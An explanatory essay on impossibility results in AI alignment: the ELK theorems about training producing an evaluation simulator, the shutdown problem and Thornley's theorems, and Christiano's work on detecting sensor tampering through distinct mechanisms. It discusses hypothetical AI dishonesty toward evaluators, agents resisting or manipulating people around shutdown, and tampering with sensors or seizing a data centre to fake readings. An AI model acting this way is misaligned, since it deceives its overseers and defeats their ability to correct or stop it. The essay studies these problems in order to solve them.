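Pierre Wantzel found a property shared by every compass-and-straightedge construction and used it to prove that none can trisect an arbitrary angle. Researchers can sometimes prove a similar result after a series of alignment proposals has failed. One way is to show that no method in a class can distinguish a good outcome from a bad one, which is how Friedl and colleagues prove their theorem about ELK. Another is to show that the requirements for success contradict each other, as several papers have tried to do for building an AI that lets people switch it off.

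### Outcomes that look the same

A proof that methods can't tell two outcomes apart has three steps:

1. Fix the class of methods, the information they may use, and what counts as success.
2. Find two outcomes that look identical to every method in the class, only one of which is acceptable.
3. Show that no method in the class can be sure of getting the acceptable one.

For example, no rule that reports "safe" or "stolen" based only on the SmartVault's camera footage can be right in every situation. In one situation the diamond is in the room, and in another a thief has replaced it with a copy that looks the same on camera. The footage is identical, so any fixed rule gives the same report in both, and one of the two reports is wrong.

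Choosing at random doesn't help. Suppose a rule reports "safe" with probability r when it sees this footage. It is wrong with probability 1 − r if the diamond is there and with probability r if it isn't. These add up to 1, so in at least one of the situations the rule is wrong at least half the time. This is true of every such rule, including those nobody has thought of. It is also true however much computing the rule uses, because the footage doesn't contain the missing information. (Proofs that rest on computing limits concern a different case, in which the information is there but costs too much to extract.)

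The conclusion depends on what the first step fixed. If the owner may also weigh the stone, the two situations may no longer look the same. If no thief can make a perfect copy, one of the situations can't happen.

To find such a proof, a researcher can start from the bad outcome that recurs across the failed proposals and ask what each proposal would have had to observe to avoid it. If none of them could observe it, the class to study is every method that can't observe it. In ARC's work on ELK, the recurring bad outcome was the human simulator. The proposals that improved the training labels all failed because the labels don't show whether training has produced a simulator or a direct translator.

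### Defining ELK exactly

Friedl and colleagues first had to define the methods and the standard of success, which they did with causal influence diagrams. A causal influence diagram is a Bayes net that also has decision nodes, where an agent makes a choice, and utility nodes, which score the result. An arrow from a variable into a decision means that the agent sees that variable before it decides.

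The main example is an AI that answers questions about the weather from a report of the temperature, rainfall and wind speed. In the diagram, these three measurements have arrows into the AI's answer. Sunshine affects the measurements but has no arrow into the answer, because the report doesn't include it. It also has no arrow into the utility, because the developers can't reward the AI for being right about something they don't observe.

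A variable is latent for someone who doesn't observe it directly. The AI may know more than its developers about a variable that is latent for them, because it has better instruments or understands the same data better. For example, a drone may stream laser-scanner readings that its operator can't interpret.

The diagram also represents new situations as distributional shifts, which replace the probabilities of some variables. For example, the weather AI might start to receive reports from a hotter country. The developers can train under some set S of distributions, which is usually much smaller than the set of all possible ones.

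A training strategy consists of a reward that depends only on variables the developers observe, a procedure for collecting data under distributions in S, and an algorithm that takes an initial agent and the data and returns a trained agent.

The paper defines an agent as having a policy for each distribution, where a policy is a rule for choosing an answer from what the agent sees. An agent is robustly capable if its policy earns the highest possible expected utility under every distribution, and robustly capable on S if this holds for every distribution in S. Suppose the wind gauge jams, so the reports always show no wind. If the weather AI's reward depends on the real wind speed, a robustly capable agent stops relying on the gauge and works out its answer from the other measurements.

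An answer is honest if it is the value that the agent considers most probable, given its own model of the world and what it observes. An honest answer can be false. In one of the paper's examples, a football referee honestly overrules a correct call because he wrongly believes that his linesmen have taken bribes.

Developers usually can't observe an AI's beliefs, so they can't reward honesty directly, but they can reward true answers to questions whose answers they know. Friedl and colleagues prove that this is nearly as good, under some conditions. If an agent's information determines the answer and the agent is capable enough, its honest policies are exactly the truthful ones. Rewarding truth in training therefore does encourage honesty, but it remains unclear what happens on questions the developers couldn't include.

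The most important definition for that question is goal-environment ambiguity. Training on a set of distributions S is ambiguous between two utility functions if the same policies are optimal for both on every distribution in S. An agent pursuing either goal can then behave perfectly throughout training.

### The ELK theorem

Another of the paper's examples is an AI that learns to predict whether pieces of code are correct, with a human engineer supplying the labels. Suppose the engineer recognises working code and obvious bugs but takes code with a subtle bug for working code. An honest agent reports what it believes, and we assume it can spot subtle bugs. An evaluation simulator, which is the paper's general name for the human simulator, reports what the engineer would say. Some invented numbers show how they compare on 100 pieces of code:

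| | Working | Obvious bug | Subtle bug | Honest agent's correct answers | Simulator's correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In training | 60 | 40 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| After training | 50 | 20 | 30 | 100 | 70 |

Let U be a utility function that assigns 1 to the answer most likely to be true, and let Ũ be one that assigns 1 to the answer that matches the engineer's. On the training code, the same policy is best for both, so the training is ambiguous between them. On the later code, the best policy for Ũ gets only 70 of the 100 answers right.

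Friedl and colleagues say that Ũ substantially diverges from U if, under some distribution, every policy that is optimal for Ũ does very badly by the standard of U. Their general result, Lemma 1, has nothing to do with honesty in particular:

*Lemma 1.* Suppose a training strategy may produce any agent that is robustly capable on S with respect to the training utility U. Suppose also that training under S is ambiguous between U and some Ũ that substantially diverges from U. Then the strategy may produce an agent that pursues Ũ under some distribution outside S and does very badly there according to U.

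The proof uses an agent that is perfectly capable at pursuing Ũ under every distribution. Its policies are optimal for Ũ on S, so by ambiguity they are also optimal for U on S. The strategy may therefore produce this agent. By substantial divergence, there is a distribution outside S where every policy that is optimal for Ũ does very badly on U, so this agent does very badly on U there.

The impossibility theorem applies the lemma to an evaluator who is always right in training:

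*Theorem 5.2.* Suppose training rewards answers that match the evaluator's best guess, and the evaluator makes no mistakes under the distributions in S but does under some distribution outside S. A training strategy that is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable on S may then produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

The proof uses the same two utility functions as the code example. Since the evaluator is always right in training, the answer most likely to be true also matches the evaluator throughout S, so training is ambiguous between U and Ũ. U and Ũ differ on at least one question outside S, so the result follows from the lemma.

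The proof moves quickly from one mistake to substantial divergence. In the code example, if only 1 in 100 new pieces of code had a subtle bug, the simulator would still get 99 of every 100 answers right, which is not very bad. The proof also requires a distribution in which such code is common. This is a mild requirement in the paper's framework, because every change to the probabilities counts as a possible distribution. If someone wrote code to fool the engineer, all of it might have subtle bugs, and the simulator would then get every answer wrong.

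Evaluators who make mistakes in training cause a worse problem:

*Theorem 5.1.* If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest, because it is the evaluation simulator.

A mistake is learnable if an agent with the available information would predict one answer from the evaluator but judge another most likely to be true. Suppose 3 of the 100 training examples have subtle bugs, and the engineer approves all three. The honest agent matches 97 labels and the simulator matches 100, so only the simulator is optimal. If the engineer had instead mislabelled 3 examples at random, no agent could predict which ones, and the honest answer would still be the best guess at each label.

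The proof also has to rule out that the agent shares the engineer's mistaken beliefs and is honestly wrong. It relies on an earlier result by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, two of the paper's authors, that in almost all environments of a certain kind, an agent that performs well under every distributional shift must have learned an accurate causal model of its environment. Such an agent knows the code has a bug even though it reports that it doesn't.

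### What the theorem assumes

Theorem 5.2 depends most heavily on indifference. A strategy is indifferent between two agents if, as far as the developers know, it could produce either. The paper's abstract omits this condition and states the result for every feedback-based strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour.

Taken literally, that claim is too strong. By the paper's definition, a training algorithm is any map from an initial agent and a dataset to a trained agent. One such map ignores the data and always returns the same honest agent. It uses no information beyond the agent's behaviour, and it never fails. Nobody knows how to write this map down. The indifference condition excludes it by assuming that the developers don't know which of the capable agents they will get.

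The theorem is therefore partly about what developers know. Suppose researchers discovered that networks of a certain type always learn to report what they believe before they learn to imitate an evaluator. The proof would still be valid, but it wouldn't apply to developers who used those networks and stopped training at the right time. In the builder-breaker game, the builder would have to argue that the discovery holds in every possible world, which is much harder than showing that it holds for the networks people have tested.

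The theorem also gives no probability. It shows only that the strategy may produce a simulator. It would still apply to a strategy that produced an honest agent 999 times in 1,000 if the developers couldn't rule out the remaining case. This fits ARC's worst-case standard, but a developer who can accept a small risk learns little from the theorem.

Another assumption is that the humans and the AI think in terms of the same variables, so that every question refers unambiguously to something in the AI's model of the world. ARC's first counterexample depended on the opposite, since its predictor and its humans used different Bayes nets. The assumption makes the result stronger because it restricts the worlds the breaker may use without restricting the builder's methods, and the proposals still fail. A simulator can therefore arise even when the AI has no alien concepts. Friedl and colleagues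 hope that later work will drop the assumption, but note that it may then be hard even to define honesty. It isn't clear what an honest answer would be to a question about something with no counterpart in the AI's model.

The theorems have smaller restrictions too. The agent is asked only for the value of a variable, and it answers with one best guess instead of probabilities. Theorem 5.1, but not 5.2, also requires a task in which the best policy changes with the distribution and the agent's answer affects nothing else that its reward depends on.

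Several kinds of ELK proposal avoid the theorem by breaking one of these assumptions:

- Penalties on complexity, computing time and similar properties try to make training prefer the direct translator, so a strategy with a penalty that worked wouldn't be indifferent. ARC's objections to these penalties are separate, and the theorem doesn't strengthen them.
- Methods that look inside the model may be able to tell apart two agents that behave in the same way. Friedl and colleagues suggest using such methods to provide feedback during training.
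- The theorem doesn't apply if the evaluators make no mistakes under any distribution. ARC's proposal to teach people with AI assistants aims at this, and the theorem doesn't consider the computing cost that led ARC to reject it.
- Some proposals claim only that an honest agent is likely.

Of the nine proposals that ARC's report rejects, the theorem clearly covers only those that rely on better labels and leave the evaluators fallible in some cases. The penalty for inconsistency is borderline, because it scores the reporter's answers. Lemma 1 would apply if someone proved that a dishonest reporter could avoid the penalty entirely throughout training, but ARC only suspected that one could.

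Economists' methods for getting people to reveal private information don't solve ELK. In a Vickrey auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so each bidder does best by bidding what the object is worth to them. This works because the auctioneer always gives the winner the object. The developers in ELK want an agent that stays honest when they can't check its answers and nobody rewards it for them. Friedl and colleagues therefore treat ELK as a problem of shaping what the agent wants, whereas an auction takes the bidders' wants as given.

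In 2021, ARC pointed out that the translator and the simulator have the same training loss when the labels are right, and that the simulator does better when they are wrong. Theorems 5.2 and 5.1 formalize these two remarks, and each proof takes only a few lines once the definitions are in place. The formal version makes the indifference assumption explicit, so a builder can see what to attack. It also covers evaluators that aren't human, and Lemma 1 covers goals unrelated to honesty.

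But ARC had already started attacking it with its penalties. So anyone who accepted ARC's remark in 2021 should now be only slightly more confident that ELK as a whole is unsolvable.

### Requirements that contradict each other

Some impossibility proofs don't involve hidden information at all. They take the list of things a solution must do and show that nothing could do all of them. The best-known candidate in alignment is the shutdown problem, which Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set out as a small model of a larger problem, that of building an AI that doesn't resist correction. Their agent has a shutdown button and maximises the expected value of a utility function U. The programmers have written a first attempt at their real goal, U_N, which may contain mistakes. The task is to design U so that it meets five requirements:

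1. U gives the agent a reason to shut down if the programmers press the button.
2. U gives the agent no reason to stop them from pressing it.
3. U gives the agent no reason to press the button itself or get someone else to press it.
4. The agent builds other agents, or new versions of itself, only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximises U_N.

The obvious design is to use U_N if nobody presses the button and to pay a fixed amount for shutting down if someone does. Suppose normal operation is worth 10 and the chance that someone will press the button is 50%. By spending 1 unit of its normal output, the agent can lower this chance to 10% or raise it to 90%. Its expected utility then depends on the payment for shutting down:

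| Payment for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Make a press less likely | Make a press more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 8.3 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |

With a payment of 2, the agent interferes to avoid shutdown, and with a payment of 20, it interferes to cause it. Soares and colleagues prove that, in general, the first happens when the payment is too low and the second when it is too high. An agent that wants to be shut down but can't reach the button might deliberately do something harmful so that the programmers press it.

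A bonus of 10 works because the agent then has as much to gain from shutdown as from normal operation. But if the agent wins a lottery and can achieve much more than it expected, shutdown becomes a loss again.

Soares and colleagues then examine a technique developed by Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's authors, called utility indifference. It adds a correction that depends on the agent's first action a. If someone presses the button, the correction brings the agent's expected utility to exactly what it would expect from a if nobody did. The expected utility of a is then

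E[U; a] = E[U_N | nobody presses the button; a]

The agent will no longer give up anything to change the chance of a press in the way shown in the table. It behaves exactly as if it believed nobody would press the button. This solves the original difficulty but creates two new ones.

One example involves a coin toss worth 10 to the agent on heads and 0 on tails. If the agent only watches, its expected utility is 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands on tails. If the button isn't pressed, the coin must then have landed on heads, so the expected utility rises to 10. The agent builds the arm, which violates requirement 3. For the same reason, it would remove an arm that presses the button on heads, which violates requirement 2.

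The other difficulty arises when the agent writes software to control the machinery on a building site. Programming the machines to stop when someone presses the button would take a little extra time, and the agent acts as if nobody will press it. It therefore won't spend any time on this, however little, which violates requirement 4.

This last failure comes close to a contradiction in the list of requirements. If requirement 5 means that the agent must behave exactly like a U_N-maximiser until someone presses the button, then it must not use any resources to make its machines obey, but under requirement 4 it must. If requirement 5 means only that the agent maximises U_N as far as the other requirements allow, the contradiction disappears, but the designer has to decide how many resources the agent should use to make its machines obey. Telling it to preserve shutdown above all else would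 be a mistake, since it might use up enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

Soares and colleagues describe this as a tension between the two requirements. They thought it possible that no simple combination of U_N and a reward for shutting down would work, but didn't claim a proof and called the problem wide open. Ten years later, *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proved that no single reward, added up over time with later rewards counting for less, can make an agent meet all five requirements in every environment of a broad class.

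### Thornley's theorems

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) widens the class by assuming only that the agent's preferences satisfy some conditions that look harmless, not that the agent maximises a utility function. He also shortens the list of requirements to three. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, should not try to prevent or cause a press, and should otherwise pursue its goals competently.

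His first theorem concerns an agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. These actions change the chance of a press and nothing else about the future. The theorem has six conditions:

- The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what other options are available (Option Set Independence).
- If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z (Transitivity).
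- It judges an action by predicting what it would do or get at the next step (Backward Induction).
- It prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X and a lower chance of Y (Better Chances).
- If it is indifferent between X and Y, it doesn't mind if probability moves from one to the other.
- It doesn't care in itself whether it has tried to interfere with the button (Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation).

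By the theorem, if such an agent prefers continuing to run over shutting down, it will always try to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed. If it prefers shutting down, it will always try to cause a press. The central step of the proof uses Better Chances. Trying to prevent a press might raise the chance of continuing from 50% to 90%, and by Better Chances, an agent that would rather continue prefers 90%.

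An agent with no preference between the two futures escapes the previous theorem's conclusion, but the next theorem shows why a useful agent will rarely lack such a preference. That theorem keeps Option Set Independence and Transitivity and adds Completeness, which says that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Under these assumptions, if the agent has no preference between X and Y and prefers Z to X, it must also prefer Z to Y.

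Thornley illustrates this with an agent whose job is to discover facts. It can have a short life or a long one and discover from 0 to 5 facts in either, and it always prefers more facts for a given length of life. There are 36 pairs of a short life and a long one. Suppose the agent has no preference between a short life with 3 facts and a long life with 2. Then it must prefer a short life with 4 facts to the same long life. For each long life, there is therefore at most one short life that leaves the agent without a preference, so it lacks a preference in at most 6 of the 36 pairs. In the other 30 or more, it prefers either to live longer or to shut down sooner, and the first theorem applies.

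The third theorem shows that the time and effort normally needed to interfere with a button may not deter patient agents. Suppose the fact-finder would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, and doesn't care whether it shuts down tomorrow or spends tomorrow finding nothing and shuts down the day after. Then it would give up 50 facts today to delay the shutdown, because it prefers finding nothing today and 101 facts tomorrow before shutting down to finding 50 facts today and shutting down tomorrow. In general, patient agents that satisfy Option Set Independence, Completeness, Transitivity and one further condition will sometimes give something up to prevent or cause a press, and the more patient they are, the more they will give up.

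The theorems show that the three requirements contradict each other only if one also accepts that a competent agent needs many preferences among lives of the same length and a fair amount of patience. Thornley argues for this but doesn't prove it, and he says his theorems "suggest" that useful agents will often interfere with the button. The argument is convincing for the fact-finder, since an agent that didn't care whether it found 5 facts or none would be useless. If it holds in general, anyone who wants a useful agent that leaves the button alone has to give up at least one of the conditions.

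### What each reply gives up

Researchers have proposed giving up nearly every part of the list:

- Armstrong's utility indifference gives up Option Set Independence, according to Thornley. In the version that Soares and his co-authors examined, it also fails requirement 4.
- Thornley's own plan gives up Completeness. His agent would prefer 5 facts to 4 in lives of equal length but have no preference between a short life and a long one, even after a small improvement to either.
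- *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) gives up the ban on causing a press. An AI whose goal is to shut down would simply press the button if it could reach it, so an AI that escaped human control would switch itself off instead of doing harm. The obvious danger is that it might manipulate or threaten people to make them press the button. The paper argues that this problem is not so serious.
- The Off-Switch Game, a 2017 model by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, gives up the fixed goal. The AI tries to satisfy a human's preferences without being sure what they are, so it treats an attempt to switch it off as evidence that it is doing something wrong.
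- *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* gives up the single reward. It uses several rewards in strict order of priority, so the agent considers its task only after the safety rewards have ruled out dangerous actions.
- *Human Control* (2023) changes the standard of success. An agent solves its version of the problem if the expected result for the human is no worse than zero. It treats the agent's decision to obey separately from whether the agent and everything it has built actually shut down, so a machine that keeps running would count against the agent.

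Some of these replies can be combined. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for an uncertain goal, incomplete preferences, and utilities in which no amount of one good can make up for the loss of another.

Each reply has its own weaknesses. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that the uncertain agent defers less if its doubt about its goal is poorly calibrated or if it doesn't treat human interventions as reasonably rational. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) adds that the agent must already be trying to satisfy the human's preferences, which nobody knows how to guarantee. Soares et al. (2015) raised a related objection. An AI told to maximise people's inner satisfaction, but unsure what satisfies them, might test whether opiates or stimulants work better. It would still resist attempts to stop it from drugging people,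 because it has no doubt that satisfaction is the right goal.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, questions the list of requirements itself. He drops the ban on an AI encouraging people to shut it down, because he doesn't think this is always bad, especially if the AI is about to cause a disaster. He also argues that preventing an existential catastrophe only requires an AI to accept shutdown when its actions would lead to one, and that existing arguments don't show this narrower requirement is hard to meet. He argues that the technical solutions researchers have proposed greatly reduce performance, and he leaves open whether the loss is acceptable. An agent that meets only the narrower requirement could still resist shutdown when it was causing lesser harm, which Soares and his co-authors wanted to prevent.

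It is also unsettled whether the five original requirements contradict each other. *Corrigibility Transformation* claims to give a method that turns any goal into one that meets requirements 1, 2, 3 and 5, with an extension that deals with requirement 4. This seems to conflict with the impossibility proof from the same year, but the two papers may define the requirements or the allowed rewards differently, so calling the list contradictory requires comparing those definitions first.

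Perhaps the most natural reply is to train the agent to dislike interfering with the button, which violates the last condition of Thornley's first theorem. He accepts that an agent with a strong and general dislike of interfering would be safe, but doubts that anyone could be confident of having trained one. Developers might reward an agent for not blocking the button, not hiding it and not lying about it. The agent might learn to avoid interference in general or only those three things, and its behaviour in training would be the same either way.

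Lemma 1 in the ELK paper describes exactly this situation. If both goals have the same optimal policies in training, and the developers can't tell which one training will instil, they may get the agent that avoids only the methods they thought of. By the third theorem, a patient agent might then give up a lot to find a method they missed.

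## Looking for a hard case that no efficient method can solve

A perfect copy of the diamond defeats every rule based on the camera footage because the footage doesn't show whether the diamond is real. A problem can also be unsolvable when the information is available but extracting it takes too much computation. ARC's rules limit computation, so a method that needs a billion years to give the right answer fails.

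To show that a task takes too much computation, computer scientists usually use a reduction, a fast procedure that turns every instance of a problem they already believe to be hard into an instance of the new task. A fast method for the new task would then also solve the old problem quickly. The breaker therefore has to turn factoring, or something else that people believe is hard, into the alignment problem. Going in the other direction is an easy mistake, and it would show only that a fast way to factor numbers would help with alignment.

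ELK makes this harder for the breaker because the predictor has to run quickly. If, while predicting the footage, the predictor computes that a thief has taken the diamond, that fact is somewhere in its computation for a reporter to find. The breaker therefore needs a predictor that correctly predicts good-looking footage both when the diamond is safe and when a convincing fake has replaced it, without ever computing which is true.

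### Two reasons for one output

Late in 2022, Christiano asked whether this could happen. He put the question in terms of mechanisms, the different reasons why a computation might give the same output. A program that outputs 1 if either test A or test B succeeds has two mechanisms for outputting 1, and running A and B separately distinguishes them. In the SmartVault, the output is a prediction of good-looking footage. The footage normally looks good because the diamond is there and the camera records it, but it can also look good because someone has skillfully tampered with the system to produce that result.

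Christiano hoped that there is always an efficient way to tell sufficiently different mechanisms apart. The SmartVault's owner could then reject any plan whose footage looked good for an unusual reason, even without understanding the reason. ARC calls this approach mechanistic anomaly detection.

He collected examples to test the hope:

- **The Game of Life.** In this simulation, simple rules switch the cells of a grid on and off. Fill a 1,000-by-1,000 square in the middle of a 10,000-by-10,000 grid at random, run a million steps, and output 1 if any cell on the right-hand edge ever comes alive. The usual reason is a glider, a small pattern that travels across the grid. Much more rarely, a different travelling pattern gets there. Anyone who looks at the grid can see which it was.
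- **Determinants.** The determinant of a square table of numbers is a sum of signed products, each of which takes one entry from every row and column. It can be zero because every product contains a zero, or because the products happen to cancel. The table with rows (2, 3) and (4, 6) has determinant 2×6 − 3×4 = 0. Replacing its entries with other non-zero numbers, say (1, 5) and (2, 7), gives −3, so the zero was a coincidence. The table with rows (2, 0) and (4, 0) gives zero whatever the non-zero entries are.
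- **Scrambled programs.** Suppose someone obfuscates the program that runs A or B. A method for telling the mechanisms apart still exists, which is to unscramble the program and run A and B. Finding that method from the scrambled program alone may be very hard.

The scrambled program shows that whether an efficient method exists is a separate question from whether anyone can find it given the model. A commenter on Christiano's question drew this distinction, and Christiano agreed with most of it. He wasn't worried about scrambled programs, because a training process that finds the program should find the secret key inside it about as easily. He therefore wanted a method that takes no more effort to learn than the model itself.

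Christiano didn't know of any function with two clearly distinct mechanisms and no known efficient way to tell them apart. But he put only about a 20% chance on a precise version of his hope being both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. One reason was that the claim covers every possible circuit, and he had seen nothing like it in mathematics. Another was that nobody could say exactly what "distinct" means, so few people could join the search for counterexamples, and a supporter could dismiss an awkward example by deciding that its mechanisms weren't really distinct. The failure to find a counterexample is therefore only weak evidence for his hope.

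### What a "no" would rule out

ARC's nine rejected proposals all tried to make training prefer the direct translator to the human simulator. If no efficient computation can recognise tampering, there is no efficient direct translator for training to find, so a better loss function wouldn't help.

Examining the model's internals would fail for the same reason. Interpretability research, which tries to work out what a network is computing, can help when a method for recognising tampering exists but training gives the network no reason to learn it, but not when no such method exists. Debate between AIs would also run into trouble if the best way to plan were to search through the forecasts of an opaque predictor. The debaters would have to explain the predictor or do without it, and doing without it might be safe but leave them far less capable than AIs that use it.

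Christiano thought there was a better chance for recursive reward modelling, in which people use AI assistants to help them judge the work of stronger AIs. It could still succeed if people and their assistants could protect the sensors against an attacker with a better predictor, though this needs further assumptions about the world.

A predictor of this kind would be a hard case, but it isn't obvious that the breaker may use it against narrow ELK. Under ARC's rules, the breaker has to argue that the model knows its answer is wrong, and this predictor arguably doesn't know whether the diamond is safe. Christiano accepted that one might not call this an ELK failure, or even an alignment failure. But he was reluctant to exclude it while "knowledge" remained vague, because people could then dismiss every awkward failure as something the AI didn't know. The AI would still competently carry out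 plans that disempower people.

### Numbers that pass for primes

His best candidate for a hard case comes from Fermat's test for prime numbers. To test a number n, one picks a smaller number a, computes the remainder when a^n is divided by n, and passes n if the remainder is a. Repeated squaring makes this fast even for numbers with hundreds of digits. Every prime passes, and most composite numbers, which are products of smaller numbers, soon fail as one tries different values of a. For example, 341 = 11 × 31 passes with a = 2 but fails with a = 3, where the remainder is 168.

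A few composite numbers, the Carmichael numbers, pass for every a. The smallest is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17. For any prime p that doesn't divide a, a^(p−1) leaves remainder 1 on division by p. For 3, 11 and 17, p − 1 is 2, 10 and 16, all of which divide 560. So for each of these primes that doesn't divide a, a^560 leaves remainder 1, and a^561 leaves the same remainder as a. If the prime does divide a, then a^561 and a both leave remainder 0. Either way, a^561 − a is divisible by 3, 11 and 17, so it is divisible by their product, 561.

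A prime passes the test because it has no factors except 1 and itself, while a Carmichael number passes because its factors happen to be related in a particular way. The test doesn't look for factors, so passing it doesn't show which reason applies.

Someone who treats the test as the definition of "prime" can then get a wrong answer from a search. Suppose they ask for the smallest number that passes for every a and whose digits add up to 12. No prime has digits that add up to 12, because such a number is divisible by 3, so the search returns a composite number, 561. In the SmartVault, the numbers correspond to plans, passing the test corresponds to a forecast of good-looking footage, and the primes correspond to plans that keep the diamond safe. If the owner asks for something that such plans can hardly ever achieve, the search finds a plan that fools the camera.

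For this to be a hard case, there would have to be no efficient way to separate primes from Carmichael numbers. But there is one, and it needs only a small change to Fermat's test. The Miller–Rabin test uses the fact that if n is prime, the only numbers whose squares leave remainder 1 are 1 and n − 1, or their equivalents. For n = 561, write 560 as 16 × 35, start with a^35, and keep squaring. With a = 2, the remainders are:

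| Power of 2 | Remainder on division by 561 |
|---|---|
| 2^35 | 263 |
| 2^70 | 166 |
| 2^140 | 67 |
| 2^280 | 1 |

The square of 67 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 561, but 67 is neither 1 nor 560, so 561 can't be prime. Since 67² − 1 = 66 × 68 = 4,488 = 8 × 561, 561 divides 66 × 68 without dividing either factor, which a prime can't do. For any odd composite number, at least three quarters of the possible choices of a show in this way that it is composite, so a few random choices are enough in practice.

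The candidate therefore doesn't show that distinct mechanisms can be impossible to tell apart. If anything, it slightly supports Christiano's hope, since the example that looked worst turned out to have a fast solution.

### The search for a better example

Christiano still thought the example was a problem for the second question, whether one can find the method. People knew Fermat's test for centuries before they found a fast, reliable test in the 1970s. A training process might likewise learn something like Fermat's test rather than the more complicated Miller–Rabin test.

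He described three results that would help. The first was another example, ideally with no known way to tell the mechanisms apart. The second was an automatic procedure that takes a model, an explanation of how it works and a short hint, and returns a way to tell the model's mechanisms apart. The hint should be shorter than the model and explanation together, and given Fermat's test, the procedure should return a reliable primality test. The third was a precise sense in which normal footage and tampering are distinct mechanisms but primes and Carmichael numbers are not.

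The automatic procedure would be remarkable, because it would have to rediscover a fact about primes that mathematicians took centuries to find, without using any facts about numbers. Another test, a randomised version of the AKS method, was slightly encouraging. It replaces a with a + X, where X is a variable. If n is prime, expanding (a + X)^n and dropping multiples of n leaves only a + X^n. For n = 3 and a = 1, for instance, 1 + 3X + 3X² + X³ reduces to 1 + X³. This looks so much like Fermat's test that Christiano thought one might describe it as Fermat's test with some parts randomised, but he had no general way to decide which parts.

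In several replies, people questioned whether the situation made sense. One commenter asked why people should be able to tell good outcomes from bad if the AI can't do so even in principle, and suggested that developers should instead plan for people asking for something incoherent. The primality example seems to answer part of this. "Has no smaller factors" is a clear request, and anyone can check a factor they are shown, even if nobody knows a fast way to test for primality. So people may be able to say exactly what they want without having a fast way to recognise it.

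Another commenter argued that an AI can't learn about a kind of tampering that never appears in training, just as people can't, and that the remedy is more data. Christiano replied that an AI that can't foresee a kind of tampering won't select plans that use it. He was worried about an AI that uses learned laws to predict correctly that a plan will produce good-looking footage, but can't tell why. The commenter objected that such a predictor would have to be very strange, since anything resembling a simulation of causes and effects would show the tampering. Christiano agreed that it was bizarre and thought researchers should be able to rule it out one way or another.

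### Three ways round a "no"

If distinct mechanisms can be indistinguishable, Christiano saw three ways to deal with tampering anyway.

Developers could protect the sensors so well that faking the result is harder than achieving it. They could use many redundant sensors, have AI systems look for weaknesses, and reject any plan whose recorded results look at all suspicious. A commenter suggested putting a tag with a secret cryptographic key inside the diamond and having the tag prove its identity continuously through the camera, so that a thief would have to steal the key between two frames. But if a reading is whatever ends up in a data centre, an AI that seizes the data centre can write any reading. Christiano also found it frightening to depend on the physical balance of power between AIs that would tamper if they could and the people defending the sensors.

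A weaker goal is to protect the sensors only against accidental tampering. A search through random plans would then almost never find one that fools them, so successful tampering would need a process that aims at it. That process might also recognise tampering. This is doubtful, because a system that proposes successful plans might be as unable to tell the mechanisms apart as the predictor is. But the primality example doesn't carry over easily to this case, so the question for the proposing system may differ from the question for the predictor.

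The last possibility is to define knowledge precisely, design a method that works whenever the AI knows about the tampering, and then check that it does know. Primality has little internal structure, whereas the theft of a diamond involves a series of physical events. An AI that understands those events in detail may be unable to miss the theft in the way that Fermat's test misses some composite numbers. Researchers could monitor whether the AI kept that understanding. In the builder-breaker game, relying on it would be an extra assumption.

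### Impossibility that depends on an assumption

A breaker who found a candidate with no known efficient test would still have to show that no such test exists. The result would almost certainly be a conditional impossibility proof, showing that no method in some class works if an unproved hardness assumption is true.

Number theory provides an example of this search and of how it can go wrong. Let N be the product of two odd primes, and consider numbers that share no factor with N. The Jacobi symbol of such a number is +1 if the number has the same remainder as a square when divided by both primes, or by neither, and −1 otherwise. With N = 15, both 4 and 2 have symbol +1, but 4 is a square, while 2 doesn't match a square for either 3 or 5. The symbol can be computed quickly without knowing the primes. When the primes are very large, nobody knows a fast way to tell the two kinds of +1 apart,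 and some encryption schemes are secure only if no fast way exists. A fast general method for distinguishing mechanisms would break those schemes if the two kinds of +1 count as distinct mechanisms.

Squares and non-squares with Jacobi symbol +1 probably don't count as distinct mechanisms, so the example fails even though its hardness assumption is respectable. Christiano suggested that a mechanism is a real part of the explanation if no equally simple argument leaves it out. He knew of no way to explain how often numbers pass Fermat's test without first working out how common primes are. For the Jacobi symbol, a simple argument doesn't mention squares. Multiplying by a number with symbol −1, such as 7 when N = 15, pairs every +1 with a −1, so exactly half the numbers have each symbol.

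There is good reason not to expect an unconditional proof that no efficient method can identify the mechanism. One can imagine a short record that proves tampering, just as a factor proves that a number is composite. In cases like these, an impossibility proof would also show that P ≠ NP. We can therefore infer very little from the lack of one, as with indistinguishability obfuscation.

A conditional result is evidence of hardness only to the extent that its assumption is credible. If the claimed refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds up, theorems that assume the hypothesis will still be valid but will no longer show that anything is hard. The breaker also has to show that training can produce an unreadable predictor without also being able to produce a way to read it, not just that such a predictor exists. The scrambled programs failed on this point.

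### Barrier results

Sometimes researchers can't prove a task impossible but can prove that a certain kind of argument will never settle the question. The best-known of these barrier results concern P versus NP.

The first concerned relativisation. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions of one kind in a single step. Many standard arguments about programs, such as those that run one program inside another, still work if every program can consult the same oracle. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay described one oracle that makes P equal to NP and another that makes them different. An argument that works with every oracle would give the same answer for both, so no such argument can settle P versus NP.

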